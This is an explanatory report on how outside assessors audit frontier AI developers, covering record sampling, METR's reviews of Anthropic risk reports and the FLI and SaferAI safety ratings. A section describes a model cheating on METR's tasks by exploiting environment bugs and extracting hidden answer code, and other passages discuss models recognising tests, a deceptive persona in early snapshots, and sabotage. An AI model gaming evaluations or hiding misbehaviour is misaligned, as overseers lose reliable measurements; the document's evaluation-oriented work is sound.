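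Assessors can learn from interviews what nobody wrote down, such as how a rule works when a release is two days away, and which records to ask for. But people misremember, defend their own team, and guess about things they haven't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because individual gains don't translate directly into a faster company. For example, if AI speeds up half the work in a project twelvefold and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

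Assessors get better answers by asking about specific events. If they ask "Who checked the machine before your last test, and how?", they can compare the answer with a log. A general question such as "Is testing here safe?" encourages people to guess.

### Inspecting records

An automatic log made during a test is usually better evidence than an engineer's memory of it. Forms are less reliable than logs because somebody can tick "isolation confirmed" without looking. The assessors should therefore check some of Northmoor's ticks against the network settings on the day of the test. They also need to know whether the archive is complete, because a sample can't include a test that nobody recorded. One way to find such tests is to compare the archive with records that staff kept for another purpose, such as bills for computing time.

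The 30 tests in the earlier example, of which 22 were confirmed, were Northmoor's most recent and may not be typical of the year. The assessors should sample at random from the whole year's tests.

Suppose Northmoor ran 600 hacking tests in the year and the assessors want to check its other promise, that someone watches the logs during each test. They draw 60 tests at random and find that someone watched all 60. If the share of unwatched tests were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5 percent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 0.049. The assessors can report a 95 percent upper bound of about 4.9 percent on the share of unwatched tests. If the share were higher than that, a sample of 60 would contain no unwatched tests less than one time in twenty.

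Even with that result, nearly 30 tests in the year could have gone unwatched. The formula assumes a very large archive, so it slightly overstates the bound for one of 600. To lower the bound to 1 percent in a large archive, the assessors would need about 300 clean records, which is a lot to read for one criterion.

The calculation fails if Northmoor picks the 60 records, and it can mislead if failures cluster. Suppose 40 of the 600 tests took place in the last days before a release, when staff are most likely to cut corners. A random sample of 60 will include only about four of them. Even if all four records are clean, the failure rate in those days could still be about half. The assessors should draw a separate, larger sample from those days, or read all 40 records.

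### Confirming the developer's work or testing its conclusion

For model evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of frontier developers, separates two jobs that are easy to confuse. In confirmation, assessors examine how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the results support its conclusion. In what the Forum calls a robustness assessment, they test the conclusion by methods of their own. (The Forum also lists supplementation, where outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff.)

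Suppose Northmoor claims that its model can't meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, because the model scored badly on 200 laboratory questions. The assessors could confirm this in three ways:

- They could put the same questions to the same model and score the answers by the same rules, which the Forum calls replication.
- They could review the method and ask whether the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or only a general knowledge of microbiology.
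- They could follow the whole argument from the score to the decision to release, looking for weak steps and unstated assumptions, in a holistic review.

Replication can uncover scoring errors and show that small changes in a question's wording alter the result. But it requires a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, which the Forum admits are often difficult to get. A model may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Replication also reproduces any flaw in the test's design. If Northmoor's questions were about the wrong subject, repeating the test would not reveal it. A review of the method could find that flaw but would miss a bug that appears only when someone runs the test.

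In a robustness assessment, a biologist would write new tasks, or try to get dangerous help out of the model in ways Northmoor hadn't considered. If the model still gives no dangerous help, the company's claim has held up in a test the company didn't design. If it does, the claim may be wrong even if Northmoor scored its 200 questions correctly.

The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, and that models close to one might benefit from both kinds of assessment. This saves money, but it's somewhat circular, because the developer's own tests usually determine how far away the model seems to be. If Northmoor's tests underestimate how close a model is to the threshold, the model may get only targeted confirmation. Assessors should therefore run at least a few tests of their own every time.

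New tests can mislead as well. Testers with too little time or skill may fail to bring out an ability and then report that the model lacks it. Tests also favour tasks that a computer can mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. An assessor who tested only coding would have overestimated how much of a researcher's job these models could take over.

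### A model that cheated

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, shows how a well-resourced test can fail to produce a usable number. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), access to the model's private reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

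The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
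|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of these tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting the cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

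METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. That is reasonable, but it relies much more on the developer's figures and an extrapolation than on METR's own test. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reported no changes to its conclusions, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

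METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so overtly and that OpenAI had shared internal incidents, since this suggested that the company would also notice worse misconduct. A later model that cheats less will be harder to interpret, because it may behave better or may have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR argues that a traditional pre-release test can't show which is true, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

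### What a test of the final model misses

Developers use their models before releasing them. Most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from unreleased models, and The Indian Express lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. An assessor who looked only at public models would have estimated a smaller acceleration. The document describing Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model put the company's progress at 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR estimated 1.9 using the company's index of test scores, and Infobae attributes the difference to METR's use of data from newer, unreleased models.

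If Northmoor finishes training a model in January, lets its engineers use it from February and releases it in June, a test in May comes after three months of internal use. In that time the model may have written code for its successor, had access to company systems or been stolen. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and in an exercise with four developers in early 2026 it looked at agents in internal use.

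Assessors also can't tell from the finished model how the company trained it. When METR reviewed a risk report on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early snapshots of the model, and about what the company had done to remove it. A test of the final version might have found no trace of the persona, but it could not have shown whether training had removed the tendency or only its visible signs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* advises assessors to ask whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

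Assessors need to know when staff began using each internal model, and need to test some models at intervals during training. They should also ask for the results of abandoned training runs. A developer may stop a run because the model behaved badly, and that run could be more informative than the one that produced the released model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports explain why the company believes its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them, and its reviews are the best public record of how an assessor decides whether evidence is good enough. In the reviews of October 2025 and May 2026, METR graded the main claims on whether Anthropic had provided adequate information and whether the reasoning was rigorous, and separately stated whether it agreed with them.

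In the first case, from October 2025, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model acts against people's intentions in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR saw the unredacted report, a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data and the answers to its assurance checklist. It also interviewed key employees and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

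METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was very low but objects to parts of the argument. Anthropic had cited the model's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, since a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable. It also found the claim about complex plans too vague about which tasks counted as complex.

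An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. The changes made the report better, but readers of the final version see stronger arguments than Anthropic first made. METR addressed this problem in 2026 by publishing two versions of its reviews, one of the report as first received and another that took Anthropic's changes into account.

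In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6. METR was concerned that the model might have recognised some tests as tests and behaved better in them, and it knew of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An assessor who must reach a conclusion before release doesn't have that evidence.

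METR's May review is the most instructive. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its models had reached the top of most of its tests for autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

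METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 percent and one who thought it was 45 percent would have ticked the same box.
- The survey opened by telling staff that it was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out. One heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
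- Five people initially gave an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up with those five but not with the others, which could only move the result in one direction.
- Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. Its larger objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey, was that progress could speed up dramatically without any model replacing a researcher if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research.

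METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that the public model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Publishing only METR's agreement would have left out most of what the review found.

By August the question was how much AI was already speeding up research. In the public version of its new report, Anthropic described the effect as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading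 indicators.

The public sentence was true of the 1.97 estimate, which is below 2, but it did not show how close the estimate was to the limit or that the company was unsure whether the true figure was above it. This mattered because a doubling of the pace of progress is part of Anthropic's own threshold for automated research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Assessors should compare a developer's public claims with the private versions line by line, because a reader of the public version alone could not have discovered the understatement.

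METR published this review together with its own assessment of the acceleration. For that assessment, four researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. They derived the estimate of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, from the growth in test scores. They used data on computing power to rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling, though hard to interpret. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it is hard to argue that they just found what they were looking for.

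METR gave reasons why the measured acceleration might be too large or too small. It might be too large because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. It would be too small if further automation is already speeding up progress again. OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The two companies may really differ, or they may have measured different things, and one team with access to both could find out which.

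METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the public has to rely heavily on METR's judgement because of Anthropic's redactions. This makes the team's independence more important than usual. Mother Jones reports that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR disclosed this, and its updated policy would now require someone in that position to step aside.

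### What a second team would add

Suppose Northmoor's safety argument has a serious flaw. One team would find it with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so at least one finds it with probability 0.8.

Now suppose that both teams depend on the same folder, and that in a quarter of such cases Northmoor has left out the document that reveals the flaw, so neither team can find it. For their individual success rates to stay at 0.6 and 0.5, the teams must find the flaw with probability 0.8 and about 0.67 when the document is included. Together they find it with probability 0.75 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.33), which is 0.7. Adding more teams could not raise this above 0.75, because none of them would have the missing document. Shared methods, such as a common AI judge, have the same effect.

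The second team should therefore start from different evidence, such as raw logs if the first team starts with policies. It could also choose its own interviewees and write down its findings before reading the first team's. The organisers can then use the overlap between the two lists of findings to estimate how many weaknesses both teams missed. If the first team finds 12 weaknesses, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four probably remain. This estimate also assumes that the teams' findings are independent and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. If both teams tend to miss the same weaknesses, their lists overlap more, so the estimated total is too low and the review looks more complete than it is.

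### Writing a conclusion that states its limits

"Northmoor monitors its tests effectively" is a poor conclusion even if it is true, because readers can't tell what the assessors checked. For the sample of 60, a better version would be:

The assessors drew 60 tests at random from the 600 Northmoor recorded last year and found that someone had watched the logs in all 60. It is therefore unlikely that the logs went unwatched in more than 4.9 percent of the recorded tests. The assessors also compared the list of tests with computing bills and found no tests missing from the list. They did not check how closely the staff were watching, and the sample included too few tests from the days before a release to support a conclusion about those tests.

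It is longer, but a board member could act on it, for instance by asking for a check of the days before releases.

When the assessors review an argument rather than a practice, they should state separately whether they believe the claim and whether the developer's evidence supports it, as METR did in May. If they believe the claim for other reasons, they should give them. They should also identify what they took on trust, and say which findings are tentative so that readers don't mistake them for firm results. For example, METR reported that it had found no major bottleneck likely to stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but added that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and that it wasn't confident in this finding.

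Sometimes the honest conclusion is "not enough evidence". The assessors should then explain why, because the possible reasons reflect very differently on the developer.

| Why the evidence is missing | What the assessors could write |
|---|---|
| Northmoor refused | Not enough evidence. Northmoor declined to provide the logs for March to May, citing customer privacy. |
| Nobody kept it | Not enough evidence. Northmoor kept no logs before April and can't show that anyone watched those tests. |
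| The assessors ran out of time | Not enough evidence. The assessors had read 20 of the 60 sampled records when the review ended. |
| No reliable method exists | Not enough evidence. The model cheated so often that the test gave no usable estimate of its abilities. |

None of these should count as a pass, because otherwise a developer could do better by keeping worse records. In the second case, Northmoor may also have broken a separate requirement to keep logs, and the assessors should report that as its own finding. In the third, they can still publish their weaker result. If they read the records in random order and all 20 were clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14 percent.

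## Rating practices and reaching a joint judgement

A full review of Northmoor would produce dozens of findings like "22 of 30 tests". A board member who wants to know whether the company is careful enough can't weigh them all, so the assessors rate each criterion and may combine the ratings into one score. Both steps involve choices that can change which developer looks best.

### Choosing a scale

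Pass-or-fail ratings suit requirements with a clear threshold, such as reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. They work less well for isolating test machines. Northmoor, with isolation confirmed in 22 of 30 tests, would fail alongside a rival with 3, and would get no credit for improving to 28. A graded scale shows these differences, but only if the assessors write down beforehand what each score means, so that they don't give different scores to the same result.

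Policy and practice need separate scores. For the isolation of test machines, the two scales might look like this:

| Score | What the policy requires | What staff did in the sampled tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Confirmed isolation in fewer than half |
| 1 | Isolation, but no check | Confirmed it in at least half |
| 2 | A check before some tests | At least 70 percent |
| 3 | A check before every test | At least 90 percent |
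| 4 | A check before every test by a named engineer, who keeps proof | All of them, and the network settings agree |

Northmoor scores 3 for policy and 2 for practice, with 73 percent compliance. Suppose a rival's rules require isolation but no check, and its engineers check every time anyway. The rival scores 1 for policy and 4 for practice. Both companies average 2.5, but they need different fixes. Northmoor has to enforce its existing rule, and the rival has to add the check to its written rules before those engineers leave.

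Other raters also avoid combining different things in one score. The Financial Action Task Force, which rates countries' defences against money laundering, scores rules and results separately. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, dropped the "Reputation" category from its rating of AI services because it mixed the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour.

### When an average hides a dangerous gap

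Suppose assessors score two developers from 0 to 4 on three safeguards against theft of their model weights.

| | Safeguard 1 | Safeguard 2 | Safeguard 3 | Average | At least 1 on each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.67 | No |
| Developer B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 | Yes |

Developer A leads on average score but fails if every criterion requires a score of at least 1. Which result is more informative depends on how the safeguards combine. For example, a safeguard scored 4 might stop 90 percent of attempts, one scored 3 might stop 70 percent, one scored 2 might stop 50 percent, and one scored 0 might stop none.

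If a thief has to get past all three safeguards, and the safeguards fail independently, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 1 percent of attempts succeed against A, compared with 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent against B. A is better protected, and failing it because of the 0 would be a mistake. But if each safeguard protects a separate entrance, a thief who knows this will use A's unguarded one and succeed every time, compared with half the time against B. In this case, averaging the scores would hide a dangerous gap.

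Many of the practices that assessors rate protect against different harms, so strength in one doesn't offset weakness in another. For example, thorough biology tests don't stop a developer from releasing a model that can hack, and a good whistleblowing policy doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights. The team should therefore set a minimum score for each practice whose failure could cause severe harm by itself, and average only the scores of practices that can make up for one another.

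A minimum score makes the overall result depend on a single judgement, here whether A's third safeguard scores 0 or 1. Criteria with a minimum therefore need the best evidence and a second scorer. If the assessors can't score that safeguard, A's average could be from 2.67 to 4. They should publish that range and record that A has not yet shown that it meets the minimum.

Weights can also reverse the order. If the third safeguard gets more than three sevenths (about 43 percent) of the total weight and the other two share the rest equally, B overtakes A. The organisers should set the weights before anyone scores, then recalculate with other reasonable weights and report whether the order changes.

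### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known comparative rating of AI developers. The Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. It rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence, collected up to 3 June, is mainly company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. The Institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five companies answered.

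For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside reviewers, most of them professors, graded the domains in which they had expertise. They could weight the indicators within each domain as they saw fit. The Institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains. The previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), was published in December.

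| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
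| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not rated | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety means preparedness for extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Six of the nine companies fail this domain, and the best grade is a D+. Anthropic still finishes with a C+ overall because its B+ for information sharing counts as much as its D+ for existential safety. Only the top three companies would pass if the standard required at least a D in every domain, and none would pass if it required at least a C-.

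Small score changes between the editions mean little, because the rating method and the panel also changed. The Institute added indicators for major safety incidents and military use, both under current harms. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 and crossed a grade boundary. The table in the July edition shows the C, but the text still gives a C+. The larger changes are harder to dismiss. xAI lost 0.52 points and fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta gained 0.22 and rose from sixth to fourth.

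A single letter grade can conceal a lot about a safety framework. Between the two assessments, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally, yet its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the reviewers also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of all, with clear definitions, thresholds and provisions for outside review. Both judgements can be right, and separate scores for how detailed a framework is and how firmly it binds the company would have let readers see both.

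### Sixty-five criteria for twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing AI risks, produced a narrower and more systematic rating. It assessed only what twelve companies commit to in their safety frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a fixed weight and can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total.

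| Group of criteria | Highest score | Median | If one company adopted every best practice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risk within the company | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

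OpenAI came second overall with 33 percent, followed by G42 of the United Arab Emirates with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18, xAI and Nvidia 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The ratings use Anthropic's framework from before its rewrite in February 2026.

The main gaps are in basic practices. No company scored above 10 percent on looking for unknown kinds of risk before release, and none defined how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent, and seven of the twelve frameworks contained nothing about an internal audit of AI risk. Most companies could improve their governance scores a lot by copying their peers, because the best existing practices combined would score 75 percent. For risk analysis, the equivalent total is only 39 percent, perhaps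 because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

All twelve companies scored 0 on a commitment not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. Anyone negotiating an access agreement would want to know this, but the criterion hardly affects the totals. It makes up 15 percent of a subgroup on transparency, which is 10 percent of a section on monitoring, which is half of one of the four groups. A company that made the commitment in full would therefore gain only about 0.19 percentage points (0.15 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.25), while involving external auditors is worth up to 2.5 points.

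Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI also means little. A criterion of average weight counts for about 1.5 percent of the total, so a change of 25 points on it moves the total by about 0.4. Three such changes would be enough to reverse the order. SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable scorers might disagree about the boundaries between steps.

SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third. SaferAI discloses its role in a footnote, and the score may well be fair, but in a joint assessment, assessors should leave frameworks they helped write for others to rate.

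### What public documents can't show

Neither rating could have found that Northmoor skipped the isolation check in eight tests, because reviewers working from public documents would see the company's promise and give it a good score. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) notes that companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model's abilities and limits), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

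The two ratings differ most strikingly on xAI. SaferAI gave xAI's framework 58 percent on risk culture, second only to Anthropic's, for its language about taking safety seriously, possible staff surveys and whistleblower protection. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The two groups looked at different evidence at different times, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other. But a reader who saw only SaferAI's score could easily think xAI was one of the more careful companies.

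Both organisations acknowledge this weakness. The Future of Life Institute says that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it often can't distinguish poor safety practices from poor disclosure. It doesn't try to rate what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely publish the figures. It says it chose indicators for which public evidence shows meaningful differences, and that the survey fills some of the gaps. This is a sensible way to design a public rating, but the survey answers are also the companies' own statements.

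SaferAI argues that a company with strong private practices and a thin framework deserves its low score, because the rating covers practices that companies ought to document publicly. That is a fair way to judge the framework, but not the company. SaferAI accepts that its criteria mostly check whether a process exists, so a company could score well for having capability thresholds that are much too high, or for hiring an incompetent auditor. SaferAI says that outsiders can't tell weak practice from weak documentation without independent audits.

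Some critics doubt the raters' impartiality. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its panel share its concerns. In its published methodology, the Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and concedes that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. Being worried about AI isn't a conflict of interest in the way that owning shares in a developer is, and most people qualified to grade existential safety have a view on it. But one indicator records whether a company endorsed the Institute's own statement against developing superintelligence. Organisers of a joint assessment should leave their own campaigns out of the criteria and include some reviewers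 who are less worried about AI.

Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers decide how to adapt the models and can add their own safety controls. This objection is partly valid for the indicator on whether safeguards survive further training, since a company can't control what others do with weights they have downloaded. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, since a company with open models could publish one as easily as any other.

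The two ratings also disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead because Meta describes its threat scenarios in more detail and Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary wording. The Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind well ahead overall, and slightly ahead even on safety frameworks, where its reviewers used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The frameworks had changed between the two ratings, but the reviewers could also weigh the indicators as they liked. Shared criteria and evidence don't guarantee the same result, so a joint assessment also needs a scoring procedure.

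### From separate scores to a joint one

Before they see any of Northmoor's evidence, all the reviewers should score the same practice cases, perhaps ten. The organisers make these from old files, changing the identifying details. The reviewers then compare scores and rewrite any description they interpreted differently. The government institutes that tested AI agents together also recommend settling borderline cases in advance.

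When separate teams work at separate developers and can't see each other's evidence, the practice cases can also show whether one team rates more strictly than another. Suppose the team assessing Northmoor gives the ten cases an average of 1.8 and the team assessing its rival gives them 2.4. If the published results then show Northmoor 0.6 points behind, the whole gap may come from its stricter reviewers. The report should state this difference between the teams but not simply subtract it from the results, because a team can be strict about some criteria and lenient about others.

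Next, each reviewer scores the real evidence alone, in writing, with a reason and a reference to the documents used. A team that covers several developers should finish one criterion for all of them before starting the next, so that a good impression of a company's security doesn't raise its score for governance. SaferAI instead had one researcher score three of the four groups and another score governance, and two more then reviewed all the scores. This takes less work and catches inconsistencies, but people who have seen a score tend to stay close to it, and nobody can calculate afterwards how often the four researchers would have agreed on their own.

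The organisers should measure how closely the reviewers' scores agree before the reviewers discuss them. They can then limit the discussion to scores that differ by two points or more, or that fall on either side of a minimum score.

Suppose one reviewer gives Northmoor a 2 for practice on isolation, because 22 of its 30 machines had a confirmed check, which is above 70 percent. Another gives it a 0, because one of the other eight could reach the internet. They agree on the facts, but the scale has no rule for an actual connection. The team could amend the scale so that any open connection means a 0, but it would then have to rescore every developer. If it is too late for that, the 2 stands and the second reviewer publishes a dissent.

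If three reviewers still give 3, 3 and 0 after the discussion, the mean is 2, a score that none of them chose. The median is 3, which does not reflect the 0. Publishing either number alone would be odd, so the report should give the median along with all three scores. If the criterion has a minimum and any reviewer scores below it, the team should not record a pass until a second organisation has checked the evidence.

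A dissent should briefly state the score the reviewer would have given, the evidence for it, and whether the disagreement concerns the facts, the scale or the seriousness of the weakness. The developer shouldn't be able to remove it except on the redaction grounds that apply to the rest of the report.

The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. This may help its reviewers to be frank, but readers can't tell whether a C means everyone chose a C or some chose an A and others an F. The reviewers sometimes differed. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. The Institute could publish the range of grades without names. In a joint assessment, where organisations sign the conclusions, readers should also know which organisation gave which score.

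### Measuring agreement with weighted kappa

The share of criteria on which two reviewers agree is easy to calculate, but it includes agreement by chance and counts small disagreements the same as large ones. Weighted kappa corrects for both. Suppose two reviewers score 40 criteria as 0 (unmet), 1 (partly met) or 2 (met). The same method works on a scale of 0 to 4 but takes more arithmetic.

| | Second reviewer: 0 | Second reviewer: 1 | Second reviewer: 2 | Total |
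|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| First reviewer: 1 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 15 |
| First reviewer: 2 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 10 | 15 | 15 | 40 |

They agree on 8 + 10 + 12 = 30 criteria, or 75 percent. On the other ten they differ by one point, so the average distance between their scores is 10/40 = 0.25.

The next step is to calculate the expected distance if each reviewer gave the same number of 0s, 1s and 2s but assigned them to criteria at random. Each reviewer gave 25 percent of the criteria a 0, 37.5 percent a 1 and 37.5 percent a 2. The chance that one gives a 0 and the other a 1 is 2 × 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.1875. For a 1 and a 2, it is 2 × 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.28125. For a 0 and a 2, it is also 0.1875, but that distance counts double. The expected distance is therefore 0.1875 + 0.28125 + 2 × 0.1875, or about 0.84.

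Weighted kappa is 1 minus the observed distance divided by the expected one: 1 − 0.25/0.84 = 0.70. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than luck gives 0. If all ten disagreements had been between a 0 and a 2, with the same totals, the reviewers would still have agreed on 75 percent of the criteria, but kappa would have fallen to 0.41. (Another common version squares the distances, which penalises large disagreements even more. The team should choose a version before scoring.)

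Kappa can mislead when nearly all the scores are the same. Suppose each of two reviewers gives a 2 to 38 of 40 criteria and a 1 to the other two, but they give their 1s to different criteria. They agree on 36 of 40, or 90 percent, yet kappa is slightly below zero, because two reviewers who give almost all 2s would agree about that often by chance. The report should therefore print the table of scores as well as kappa. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the scores are right, because reviewers can make the same mistake.

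### Whether to publish a ranking

Rankings put pressure on companies by drawing attention. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey is already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them now take part, compared with little or no interest at first. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called the participation of five companies a win for transparency in December. The number has since stayed at five, as Meta joined and xAI dropped out, while the number of companies rated rose from eight to nine.

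It is hard to tell whether the rankings have made anyone safer. In the Future of Life Institute's rankings, the leading company scored 2.64 in July 2025, then 2.67 and 2.66 in the next two editions. The indicators and the panel changed, so these scores can't prove that nothing improved, but they give little sign that companies are competing to be safer.

Meta's rise shows why companies' responses are hard to interpret. In December the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to complete the survey, strengthen its whistleblower protections and do more thorough risk assessments, among other things. By July Meta had answered the survey, published a more detailed framework and run more evaluations. Reviewers still criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what people may say about the company. Some of these changes are real progress, but answering a survey is much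 easier than letting former employees speak freely, and it is also one of the 37 indicators.

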